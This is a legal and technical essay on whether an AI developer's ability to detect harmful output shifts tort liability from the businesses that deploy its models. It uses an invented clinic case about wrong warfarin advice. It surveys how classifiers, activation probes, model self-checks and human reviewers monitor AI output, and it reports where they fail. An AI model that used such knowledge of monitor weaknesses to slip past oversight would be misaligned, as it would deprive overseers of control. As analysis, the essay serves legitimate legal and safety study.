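# When an AI developer's ability to detect harmful output should shift responsibility from the deployer

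## The question, the parties and the legal terms

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train models that write text, and supply them to other businesses and the public. Many developers also run detectors, programs that read a conversation or an answer and score how likely it is to cause harm. A business that builds the model into its own service often receives the answer without the score. When such an answer injures someone, a court has to decide who should have prevented the injury. The court will mostly apply tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, which judges developed in cases about careless drivers, slippery floors and faulty machines.

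A telephone company is a mere conduit for the bad medical advice its lines carry, because it neither writes nor assesses that advice. An AI developer's model does write the answer, and the developer's detector may flag it as dangerous before anyone reads it. Judges, legislators and buyers of AI services have to decide whether that flag should in itself add to the developer's legal responsibility, and whether it should reduce the responsibility of the deployer, the business that put the answer in front of a user.

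### Who does what

The developer trains the model, chooses its built-in safeguards and runs the detectors. The deployer builds the model into a service, sets the service's purpose, writes the model's standing instructions, and decides whether a person checks the answers. The user asks the questions. The injured person is often the user but may be a stranger, such as a cyclist hit by a driver who took a sedating drug on a chatbot's advice.

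The chain can be longer than this. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which model providers supply companies that build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf), and those companies supply the final customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links this spread of responsibility to the difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular design choice. Outsiders struggle to do so partly because developers do not publish everything about how they manage risk. An injured person will often be unable to see detector records before suing.

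The developer has a contract with the deployer, and the deployer usually has one with the user, but the developer and the user may have none. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how English law applies to new technology, expects contract to be the main way to allocate liability within the AI supply chain, with negligence likely to apply where no contract governs. In the United States too, an injured user can have a claim without a contract. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a company owes the general duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and this duty does not derive from contract, although a contract can sometimes limit it.

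In most of the lawsuits so far, one company is both developer and deployer. The early suits listed in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) are against Character Technologies, OpenAI and X.AI, over chatbots that those companies offered to the public themselves. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 more complaints against OpenAI from two days in October 2026. One suit comes close to the example below. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive. She used ChatGPT directly, not through a clinic. Rulings in such cases can show whether a company's ability to detect danger counts against it, but they will be less helpful on whether that ability shifts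 responsibility from one firm to another, because only one firm is involved.

### A clinic's medication assistant

The following example has two firms in it. It is invented, and so is every figure.

A group of 30 clinics pays for access to a developer's model through an interface that lets the clinics' software send questions and receive text. The clinic group has used the model to build a medication assistant, which gives patients about 100,000 answers a month. The developer's detector gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 before delivery. The developer has set the detector to store a flag whenever the score reaches 0.80, but not to block any answers. The clinic group cannot see the scores.

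A patient writes that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether she can add ibuprofen for a sore back. The assistant tells her that the two are safe together at ordinary doses. This is wrong because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The detector scores the answer at 0.92 and stores a flag, but the answer still reaches the patient a moment later. Nobody at the developer reads the flag. Four days later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. Her medical record, which the clinic group holds and the model never received, shows that she had a stomach ulcer two years earlier.

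How much to trust a score of 0.92 depends on the detector's error rates, and the score does not mean a 92 per cent chance of harm. This section relies only on the facts that the developer's system marked the answer as probably dangerous and that the clinic group had no sign of this.

### Negligence

The patient's most natural claim is negligence, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) illustrates with a driver who looks at a phone instead of the road. She has to prove all four elements, which are duty (the defendant owed her a duty of care), breach (it took less care than the law required), causation (the breach caused her injury) and damage (courts recognise the injury as one they can compensate).

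To prove causation, the patient must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated that sort of injury. The patient would argue that she would not have taken the ibuprofen if the developer had withheld the answer. The developer might reply that she would have bought it anyway, or that another website would have told her the same thing. Damage is easier to prove, because a bleeding stomach is a physical injury. As Ramakrishnan notes, negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a patient whom the answer only frightened would have a much weaker case.

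### Defective products

The patient might instead claim that the assistant, or the model inside it, was a defective product. Product liability is the best-known form of strict liability, which means liability without proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute, a body that publishes influential summaries of US common law, put the principle starkly in 1965: the seller of an unreasonably dangerous defective product is liable even if it "has exercised all possible care". A casebook chapter, CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, reprints that rule along with the Institute's 1998 definitions of three kinds of defect:

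- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. The chapter's example is a Ford truck whose owner blamed a badly fastened rear axle. The nearest thing in the clinic case would be a server running a corrupted copy of the model.
- A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out makes the product not reasonably safe. Every unit has the flaw, because the flaw is in the plan.
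- A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out makes the product not reasonably safe.

A manufacturing defect claim would do little for the clinic's patient, since the model worked as built. Her design claim is stronger because the developer already had a detector that could identify the answer. She can argue that the reasonable alternative was a version that blocked high-scoring answers or sent them to a pharmacist. She may also have a warning claim if months of stored flags showed that the model often made mistakes about drug combinations and the developer never told the clinic group.

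The jury judges the defendant's conduct in a negligence case and the product in a strict liability case. The two claims are similar when the complaint is a failure to warn, as the California Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991) shows. An electrician who had worked around asbestos in a naval shipyard sued the makers of asbestos products for failing to warn him. The court allowed the makers to present evidence that nobody could have known of the danger when they sold the products, reasoning that a company cannot warn of something unknowable. It still distinguished strict liability from negligence. A maker whose own tests contradicted the rest of the scientific community might reasonably decide not to warn, and so not be negligent, but it would still be strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk that the best available science had revealed. Justice Mosk, who dissented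 in part, thought this was often "a distinction without a substantial difference", since both claims depend on what the maker knew or should have known.

The distinction could still decide a case involving an AI developer. Suppose the developer's detector had missed the warfarin answer, but published research had shown that models of this type often get drug combinations wrong. The developer could argue in negligence that it reasonably relied on its own tests, but that argument would not help it in a strict liability claim for failure to warn.

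Whether strict liability applies to AI models is unsettled. Ramakrishnan calls ordinary negligence the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers, and adds that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. Gabison and Xian find that it has features of both. Plaintiffs therefore plead both strict liability and negligence, as the complaint in *Shamblin v. OpenAI* does over design and warnings, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Negligence is the firmer basis for deciding a case today, with product liability as an alternative that depends on the state and the court.

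### What a company knew, and what it should have known

Both kinds of claim depend on the company's knowledge, which can be actual or constructive. Actual knowledge is what the company actually knew. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a company as knowing because a reasonable company in its place would have found out.

The standard illustration is *Ortega v. Kmart Corp*, a 2001 California Supreme Court case in which a shopper slipped on spilled milk and injured his knee. He could not show how long the milk had been there or that any employee had seen it. The former store manager testified that an employee usually walked the aisle every 15 to 30 minutes, but admitted that the milk could have been there for two hours. The shopper did not have to prove that anyone knew about the milk. The court held that if a store has not inspected within a reasonable time, a jury may infer that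 the spill was there long enough for a careful store to find it.

The stored flag in the clinic case does not fit neatly into either actual or constructive knowledge. No employee read it, so the developer can deny actual knowledge. But the developer's own system had already checked the answer and stored the result, and Kmart had no such record. FindLaw's legal dictionary gives a wider sense of actual knowledge that includes awareness of information that "would cause a reasonable person to inquire further", but even this requires awareness, and it is doubtful that a database entry amounts to awareness by a company. The patient has a stronger argument for constructive knowledge, because a reasonable developer that scores medical answers would look at the highest scores or build a system that acts on them. However, Kmart had to inspect its floor because it already owed its customers a duty of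 care, so the Kmart case cannot by itself prove that a developer owes a duty to a clinic's patients.

### Three claims about detection

People who say that detection "makes the developer responsible" may mean any of three things. They need different proof and lead to different results.

The boldest claim is that the ability to detect harm gives a developer a duty to act that it would not otherwise have. Common-law courts are reluctant to accept this. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, the California Supreme Court held that a duty to protect someone requires a special relationship or some other circumstance that gives rise to it, and that policy reasons may still limit the duty. Noticing a danger that someone else created is not ordinarily enough. OpenAI also treats knowledge and duty as separate issues in its defence to a suit over a shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI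 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn. The clinic's patient may not need to argue that detection creates a duty, because her danger came from the model's own answer, and a company already owes ordinary care over the risks of its own activities.

The patient can instead make the more modest claim that detection is evidence that the developer breached a duty it already had. The score helps show that the risk was foreseeable, and the detector helps show that a precaution was available. This claim fits existing law best. In *Ortega* the court repeated an earlier ruling that the knowledge requirement "does not alter the basic duty to use ordinary care"; knowledge bears on whether the defendant met that duty. The evidence may not be enough if most flags at 0.80 and above are false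 alarms. A careful developer might then reasonably deliver many flagged answers, and the patient would have to show why this one, at 0.92, called for something more.

Neither of these claims concerns the clinic group's responsibility. That requires a third claim, that detection moves a duty, or part of one, from the deployer to the developer. A clinic that offers medication advice would normally have to make sure that the advice is sound. The argument for moving some of that burden is that the developer could see the danger in this answer and the clinic could not. Gabison and Xian connect such arguments with a principle from law and economics, that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident at the lowest cost. They also give the developers' reply that a provider cannot anticipate every use its customers will make of a model, and so cannot price the risk. In the clinic case, each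 party had information that the other lacked, since the developer had the score and the clinic group had the record of the ulcer.

Proof that the developer was careless does not establish that responsibility has shifted from the deployer, because both companies can owe the patient a duty and both can breach it. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that foreseeability helps establish a duty of care but does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a 2026 Colorado law allocates relative fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination suits over automated decisions. Under a rule like that, a stored flag could raise the developer's share of the damages without releasing the deployer from liability.

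Anyone deciding such a case should first establish what the detector flagged and who saw the result. They should then compare the system with tools that only pass content along, and ask whether the deployer could have judged the risk itself. Next, they should decide what the developer had to warn about, whether a warning was enough or the design had to change, and whether detecting harmful output required the developer to act to protect other people. Finally, they should check that the resulting duty does not reward developers for not looking for harmful output, and divide that duty between developer and deployer.

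## Establish what the system could detect and who saw the result

The detector in the clinic case read a finished answer and scored it just before delivery. Developers have several other ways to detect harm. Some store a number in a database, while others leave no record a court could inspect. Their accuracy also varies widely, so a judge who hears that "the system flagged it" needs to know which system and how often its flags are wrong.

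A detector's accuracy has three measures. Recall is the share of harmful items it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

### How developers detect harm

The most basic safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. The refusal is the signal, and it appears in place of an answer, so the deployer and the user both see it. When the model does answer, it leaves no score or other trace of how close it came to refusing.

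*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 dangerous medical requests, on subjects such as covert poisoning and lethal doses, and used another model to grade the replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 gave unsafe content in 0.2 per cent of cases, its GPT-5.5 in 4.1 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 8.7 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download, did so in 1.6 per cent of cases, but a version that others had adapted for medicine did so in 61.2 per cent. A deployer that retrains a model may therefore remove a protection that the developer built.

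A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. *SDGO* (Ding, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 500 disguised harmful requests, asking each model both to answer the requests and to judge whether they were harmful. One model recognised every request as harmful but gave harmful answers to 79 per cent of them. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But the result means a developer cannot prove that its model was unable to recognise a danger just by showing that the model answered.

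A classifier is a separate model that reads text and scores it for harm. An input classifier reads the user's question before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, either once it is complete or in batches as the model writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an early Anthropic system that used both. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 per cent. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

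A probe is far smaller than a separate classifier. As a model reads or writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results, which gives a running score while the model is still writing. This takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on one open model, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. However, a probe needs access to the activations, so a clinic group that only receives text through an interface cannot run one.

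Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic combined the two methods to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5 per cent, to a classifier. The final score for those exchanges is a weighted mix of both. In December 2025 the team ran this system on live traffic without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05 per cent of queries and used about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that processed every exchange in full. The team gives no recall figure for live traffic and relied instead on testers, who found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts.

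Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, do give both error rates. At Google DeepMind they trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a Gemini model doing the same job. They tested the probes on kinds of prompt that differed from the training data. One probe missed about 8 per cent of short attack requests and 22 per cent of attacks that built up over several messages. It wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of ordinary coding prompts, but almost 13 per cent of harmless questions about computer security. A developer that quotes a single false positive rate should therefore say what kind of traffic it comes from.

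It should also specify whether the rate is per answer or per conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) sets its thresholds for a whole session, because a single false flag can interrupt harmless work. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 9.5 per cent of harmless 20-answer conversations.

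All these rates depend on the threshold the developer chooses, which is the score at which the detector raises a flag. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they wanted to almost never flag ordinary users. The developer in the clinic case made a similar choice when it set its threshold at 0.80. Any document explaining such a choice is useful evidence of how the developer weighed missed harm against false alarms.

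A developer can also have the model assess its own answer after writing it. The model then produces a score or a written verdict, but only if someone has built this step into the system. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate computer code and actions such as forwarding an email. The models tended to rate the same item as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own work than when they saw it in a fresh conversation. In one test, a randomly chosen correct piece of code outscored a randomly chosen faulty one 99 per cent of the time in a fresh conversation, but 89 per cent of the time when the model wrote and rated the code in one response.

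A fresh conversation does not entirely solve the problem. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models questions about medical images, then had each model check its answers in a new conversation. On average the models accepted 71 per cent of the wrong answers, and every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. Larger models may do better. Still, a developer gains little by showing that its model approved the warfarin answer, and the patient cannot assume that asking the model again would have caught the mistake.

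Human review is the slowest method and usually happens after the user has read the answer. The reviewer confirms or corrects the flag, which makes it more reliable, but reviewers can also be wrong. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) asked three physicians to identify unsafe overconfidence in AI answers, meaning a firm diagnosis or treatment based on too little information. Afrasyab discarded one physician's ratings of a set of 90 answers. That physician had called 87.8 per cent of them unsafe, compared with 5.8 per cent of an earlier set, and had given almost identical reasons for most of them. The other two agreed on 97.1 per cent of the answers they could judge. A court should ask who the reviewer was and how carefully they read.

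### Plain misuse and subtle errors

Much of the research on detectors concerns misuse, where a person asks for something plainly dangerous. The clinic's patient asked an innocent question and received a wrong answer. That is harder to detect because neither the question nor the tone of the answer indicates danger, so the detector has to check the answer's medical content.

Li and colleagues tested the easier task by running four guardrails, which are classifiers that block requests, on their 1,100 dangerous requests and on 1,000 harmless questions from a medical licensing exam. Llama Guard, a downloadable guardrail from Meta, caught nearly all the dangerous requests but also blocked many of the exam questions. OpenAI's moderation tool almost never blocked an exam question, but it missed more than half of the dangerous requests.

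*RELIANCE* (2026) tested models on reproductive-health content from social media and found that most detected harmful content better than inaccurate content. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) is the closest test to the clinic case. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs of tasks in a simulated hospital record system, 137 by AI agents and 56 scripted, and made 416 copies with one planted error each, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped blood test. Six AI judges then looked for the errors. When given only the task and the final answer, they could not tell faulty runs from correct ones, and they flagged 56 per cent of the correct runs. When also given the agent's actions and the patient data, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than correct ones.

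The clinic developer's detector had access only to the conversation. That was enough to detect the danger in the warfarin answer, because the patient named both drugs and the combination is dangerous for almost anyone. But the conversation did not mention her ulcer. If the answer had been dangerous only because of the ulcer, the developer would have had little ability to detect it, however well its detector scored on other tests.

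Ghafouri's judges did worst on misreported values, such as a test result that contradicted the record, and caught about half of them. Ghafouri reviewed 40 runs that judges had passed as safe. In nine of them, the judge's own explanation noted the contradiction. A developer that stored such an explanation would have a written record of the danger, but a search for flags alone would miss it. Adapting a model for medicine did not guarantee better results. MedGemma, a medical model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, while the general model of the same size missed none.

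An assistant can also cause harm by leaving something out, for example by giving the normal dose of ibuprofen without mentioning warfarin. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, in which one note of each pair had a fact removed, added or altered. AI judges scored the flawed note below the sound one 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when one was missing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The judges improved when they had to list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note, but they still missed most omissions.

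What gets flagged also depends on the detector. Afrasyab had two AI judges from different companies score the same 3,534 answers. One judge rated 1,147 answers unsafe that the other rated safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Where the two disagreed, physicians agreed with the more lenient judge. A flag from the stricter judge would therefore be weak evidence that an answer was dangerous.

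| Test | Harm to detect | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Llama Guard | Dangerous medical requests | 98.6% | 7.4% |
| Li and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool | Dangerous medical requests | 46.0% | 0.2% |
| Kramár and colleagues, one probe | Short requests for help with cyberattacks | 91.9% | 0.5% on ordinary prompts, 12.75% on harmless security questions |
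| Ghafouri, Gemma 3 as judge, with patient data | Planted clinical errors | 85% | 3% |
| Fox and colleagues, check with the highest recall | Facts missing from clinical notes | 36.9% | 6.2% |
| Afrasyab, the stricter judge | Overconfident clinical answers | 6 of 6 cases | 45% |

The tests used different material, so the rows can't be used to rank the detectors. They do show that the detector in the clinic example, with 90 per cent recall and a 0.5 per cent false positive rate, performs about as well as a good probe does on plain misuse. That level of performance is a generous assumption for a detector of wrong drug advice.

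### Four levels of detection and the records that prove them

"The developer detected it" can describe very different events. The table applies four of them to the warfarin answer.

| Level | What happened | Records that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability never used | The developer had a working detector but did not run it on the clinic group's answers | Test reports, product documents and settings that show the detector was off; a new run of the same detector on the saved answer |
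| Recorded detection | The detector stored a flag that nobody read | The log entry, with its time, score, threshold and detector version |
| Flag sent to the deployer | The clinic group's software received the flag with the answer | The clinic group's log of responses, its account settings, and the code that used or ignored the flag |
| Reviewed detection | A person at the developer read the flagged answer and assessed it | Access logs, the reviewer's decision and the guidelines the reviewer followed |

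The clinic case is an example of recorded detection. The Raine and Gavalas cases are too, if the flags alleged in those complaints existed and nobody read them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, however, OpenAI staff reportedly reviewed the attacker's flagged account. The levels can overlap. A developer might send a flag to the deployer without keeping a copy, or it might compute a score and discard it immediately, in which case only the settings and the code could show that a detector had run.

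Providers' documents show what a claimant can ask for. According to Microsoft's *abuse monitoring*, authorised employees may read flagged content and confirm or correct the flag, but they need a manager's approval for each access request. Anthropic logs every time a person accesses the data it retains from its most capable models, and reviewers cannot alter the log. Such logs can show whether a person opened a conversation, and therefore whether a detection was reviewed or only recorded.

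When an automated system flags a chat for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It applies the same periods to its consumer products. A person who sues in the third year might therefore be able to prove that the system flagged a conversation but not what the conversation contained.

A claimant who relies on a recorded flag also has to show that the detector was designed to find the kind of error that caused the injury. A flag for a usage policy violation may not show this, because such a policy mainly governs what customers may do with a model, and a patient who asks about ibuprofen has probably broken no rule.

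### How the product's set-up decides who holds the signal

The same model's warning signals can go to the developer, the deployer, a cloud company or nobody, depending on how the deployer buys and configures the model.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models with filters attached. According to Microsoft's *content filter annotations*, a deployer can receive a label with each answer that gives the category of risk, its severity and whether the filter acted, even if the content was not blocked. If the clinic group had bought such a service with a category for dangerous drug advice, its own software would have received the warning, and the group could not say that it had no sign of the danger. But the standard categories are hate and fairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Wrong advice about warfarin fits none of them, so the clinic group could not use a "safe" label to judge whether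 the advice was correct.

The deployer also chooses how much to block. According to the October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a deployer could block content of low severity and above, medium and above, or only high. The deployer needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or to label content without blocking it. An application for that approval would be good evidence of who decided to let flagged answers through and what reasons the deployer gave Microsoft.

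Other settings reduce what the developer can see. Microsoft does no human review for customers it has approved for modified abuse monitoring, so a claimant against such a customer should not expect to find a flag that a person reviewed. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after returning the response under a zero data retention contract. A probe or classifier can still detect harmful output, because it can score an answer while the model writes it and needs no stored text, but a human reviewer has little to read afterwards.

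Anthropic requires 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. It then deletes the data automatically unless its safety systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. A claimant who waits two months before asking for records may find that only the flagged conversations remain.

The sales channel can change who holds the data. According to Anthropic, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google when a customer uses these models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Anthropic holds it when the customer buys through Anthropic's own platform, including the version on Amazon's cloud. A lawyer should therefore find out which channel a clinic group used before deciding where to send a request to preserve evidence.

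A downloadable model can run with no connection to its developer. Li and colleagues ran the open models in their test on a single graphics processor, and such a setup doesn't require the deployer to send any text back to the developer. The deployer then has every signal, including the activations, and could run its own probes. The developer cannot detect anything in an answer it never receives, so it can rely only on what it could have learned from testing the model before release or from user reports.

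### What the error rates do to "the developer knew"

The developer in the clinic example also supplies other health businesses. Its detector scores 1,000,000 medical answers a month, including the clinic group's 100,000. Suppose that 200 of the million are dangerous, and that the detector has 90 per cent recall and a 0.5 per cent false positive rate. It then flags 180 of the dangerous answers and misses 20. It also flags 4,999 of the 999,800 harmless answers. Of the 5,179 flags, 180 are correct, so the precision is about 3.5 per cent.

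This seems too low for such an accurate detector, but harmless answers outnumber dangerous ones by almost 5,000 to 1. A tiny error rate on so large a group produces far more flags than a high success rate on a small one. The calculation is easier to follow in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (recall ÷ false positive rate)

On average, 200 in every million answers are dangerous. The detector flags 90 per cent of dangerous answers and 0.5 per cent of harmless ones, so for every million answers it flags an average of 180 dangerous ones and 4,999 harmless ones. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall from 0.5 per cent to about 0.018 per cent.

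A detector that is precise in a published test may therefore be much less precise in use, where errors can be rarer. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports 79.8 per cent precision for a detector of medical errors, on a curated set of 260 samples. If one answer in 5,000 were dangerous, a random sample of 260 would usually contain none. Ghafouri adjusted for the error rate and calculated that if 1 per cent of runs contained an error, only 25 per cent of warnings from the best of the six judges would be right. At one in 5,000, the same calculation gives less than 1 per cent.

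A second check can greatly improve precision. If the developer sends every flagged answer to a slower, better classifier that keeps 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the false ones, 162 correct flags and about 250 false ones remain, a precision of about 39 per cent. However, the two checks together miss 38 dangerous answers, while the first alone misses 20. The improvement depends on the second check making different mistakes from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a classifier overlapped less in their judgments than two classifiers did, but Ghafouri gained little from combining six AI judges because they mostly made the same mistakes.

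These figures make "the developer knew" ambiguous. A flag with 3.5 per cent precision does not show that the developer knew this particular answer was dangerous, because roughly 28 of every 29 flagged answers were harmless, and most would still be harmless after the second check. A reviewer's decision is much stronger evidence. A pharmacist who read the warfarin answer would have recognised the mistake at once, and the detector's error rates would no longer matter to whether the developer knew.

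"The developer knew" could also mean that the developer knew dangerous answers were reaching patients. The error rates support this claim much better, provided that someone at the developer had measured them. A developer that knew its detector's precision knew that about 180 of each month's flagged answers were dangerous, even though it could not say which. If it had never measured the precision, it could have done so with little effort by reviewing a random sample of 500 flags, which would contain about 17 dangerous answers. That is an argument for constructive knowledge, much like the argument that a store should have inspected its aisles.

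Low precision alone does not make it reasonable for the developer to ignore a flag. A flag raised the chance of danger from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 29, and negligence law can require precautions against risks well below an even chance when the possible injury is serious. The burden of acting also matters. If a pharmacist needed two minutes to review each answer, all 5,179 flags would take about 173 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The 412 flags that remain after the second check would take about 14 hours.

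The 3.5 per cent is also an average over every answer that scored 0.80 or more, and the warfarin answer scored 0.92. A useful detector is right more often at higher scores. The patient should therefore ask for the developer's calibration data, which compare past scores with what reviewers later found. If half of the answers that scored above 0.90 had turned out to be dangerous, the developer would find it hard to dismiss this flag as a probable false alarm. If only one in 20 had, its failure to act would be easier to defend.

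## Compare the system with tools that only pass content along

An AI developer facing the patient's claim will want the court to treat its model as a conduit, like a telephone line. The comparison is weak because the model wrote the answer and the detector assessed it, but a court still has to decide how much each of these facts matters.

### What the law asks of a conduit

A company that only passes content along bears very little responsibility for harm, even when it knows that some customers use its service to cause it. The leading American case arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for aiding and abetting the attack. They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, that recommendation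 algorithms showed ISIS material to users most likely to be interested, and that the companies removed too little of it.

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim that social media companies had aided and abetted ISIS. The Court accepted that the companies knew they played some role in ISIS's activities. But aiding and abetting requires a conscious and blameworthy effort to help a wrongful act succeed, and the companies had treated ISIS like any other user. The Court compared them with email and mobile phone providers, who are not normally held responsible for drug deals that customers arrange by phone.

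This ruling is of limited use to an AI developer because it concerns secondary liability, which is responsibility for helping with someone else's wrong, whereas the clinic's patient accuses the developer of its own wrong. The Court also relied on facts that do not fit the clinic's developer, whose detector inspects every answer and scores it for danger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The "Just Like Everyone Else" Test* reprints a passage in which the Court observed that the platforms seemed to "transmit most content without inspecting it". The Court also described their algorithms as agnostic about the nature of the content. Lawfare reads such descriptions as likening the platforms to common carriers, businesses such as telephone companies that serve everyone on the same terms.

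The family had not identified any duty in tort law that required the platforms to remove ISIS's posts, but the Court left open the possibility that such a duty exists in some situations. Breaching that duty could support an ordinary negligence claim, though it would not amount to aiding and abetting a terrorist attack.

Three years later, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered a conduit that had received far more specific warnings. Cox supplied internet access to about 6 million subscribers. Record companies hired MarkMonitor, whose software detects illegal music sharing and traces it to an internet connection. Over about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices. According to the record companies, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that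 its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 per cent of the infringement that MarkMonitor identified. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

The Court reversed the judgment against Cox. It held that a service provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended customers to use the service to infringe. To prove intent, the copyright owner has to show that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service had no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Justice Sotomayor, writing for herself and Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was too rigid. She would have kept open a claim for aiding and abetting, where very specific knowledge can sometimes prove intent.

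MarkMonitor's notices resemble a detector's flags, so *Cox* is good authority for a company that knows about other people's harmful content and does not act on it. It is weaker authority outside copyright, because the Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement and the Court did not want to expand the exceptions that earlier cases had recognised. Cox also knew and controlled less than an AI developer does. It could trace a download to a coffee shop's connection but not to the customer who made it, and it could not directly control what people did online. The clinic developer's system had the whole conversation and could have withheld the answer.

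### Section 230 and text that a model writes

American conduits have a further defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996 partly so that websites could moderate posts without becoming liable for the ones they missed. The section bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The Supreme Court could have defined the limits of this protection in *Gonzalez v. Google*, decided on the same day as *Taamneh*. *Supreme Court rules Twitter not liable for ISIS content* (2023), on Amy Howe's blog, reports that the justices avoided a major ruling and sent the case back to the lower court.

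If Section 230 covered the warfarin answer, the detector's flag would matter much less, because the protection depends on who provided the information, not on what the service knew about it. A developer can reasonably argue for coverage. Its model learned from text that other people wrote, and it was responding to the patient's question. Search engines also select and display parts of other people's pages without becoming liable for them. The Act's definitions also cover software that analyses, digests or reorganises content, which is close to what a model does when it summarises a document.

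The argument against coverage is stronger. The developer's model, and nobody else, wrote the sentence telling this patient that the two drugs were safe together. The developer is therefore at least partly responsible for creating it, which is enough to make a company a content provider. In discussing free speech, an essay from AEI, a Washington think tank, similarly distinguishes between showing users other people's content and generating words "produced anew".

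*Software Manufacturer Denied Section 230 Immunity*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a well-known example from an earlier case, *Roommates.com*, that also helps the patient. If a website operator deletes the word "not" from a user's statement that someone "did not steal the artwork", the operator has turned an innocent message into a libel, and Section 230 does not protect the operator. A model reverses the meaning in much the same way if it learned from leaflets telling patients not to combine two drugs and then writes that the combination is safe.

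The developer could plausibly claim protection for some of the same assistant's other answers. If the assistant displayed a publisher's drug leaflet word for word, for example, the developer would be passing on someone else's information. The clinic group might also try to use Section 230 for the warfarin answer, because another company's model produced it. If that worked, the developer would be the only possible defendant, for reasons unrelated to detection. But the clinic group wrote the assistant's standing instructions and offers the assistant to its own patients, so a court could decide that the group helped develop the answer, or that the claim is about poor medical care rather than publishing.

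### Garcia v. Character Technologies

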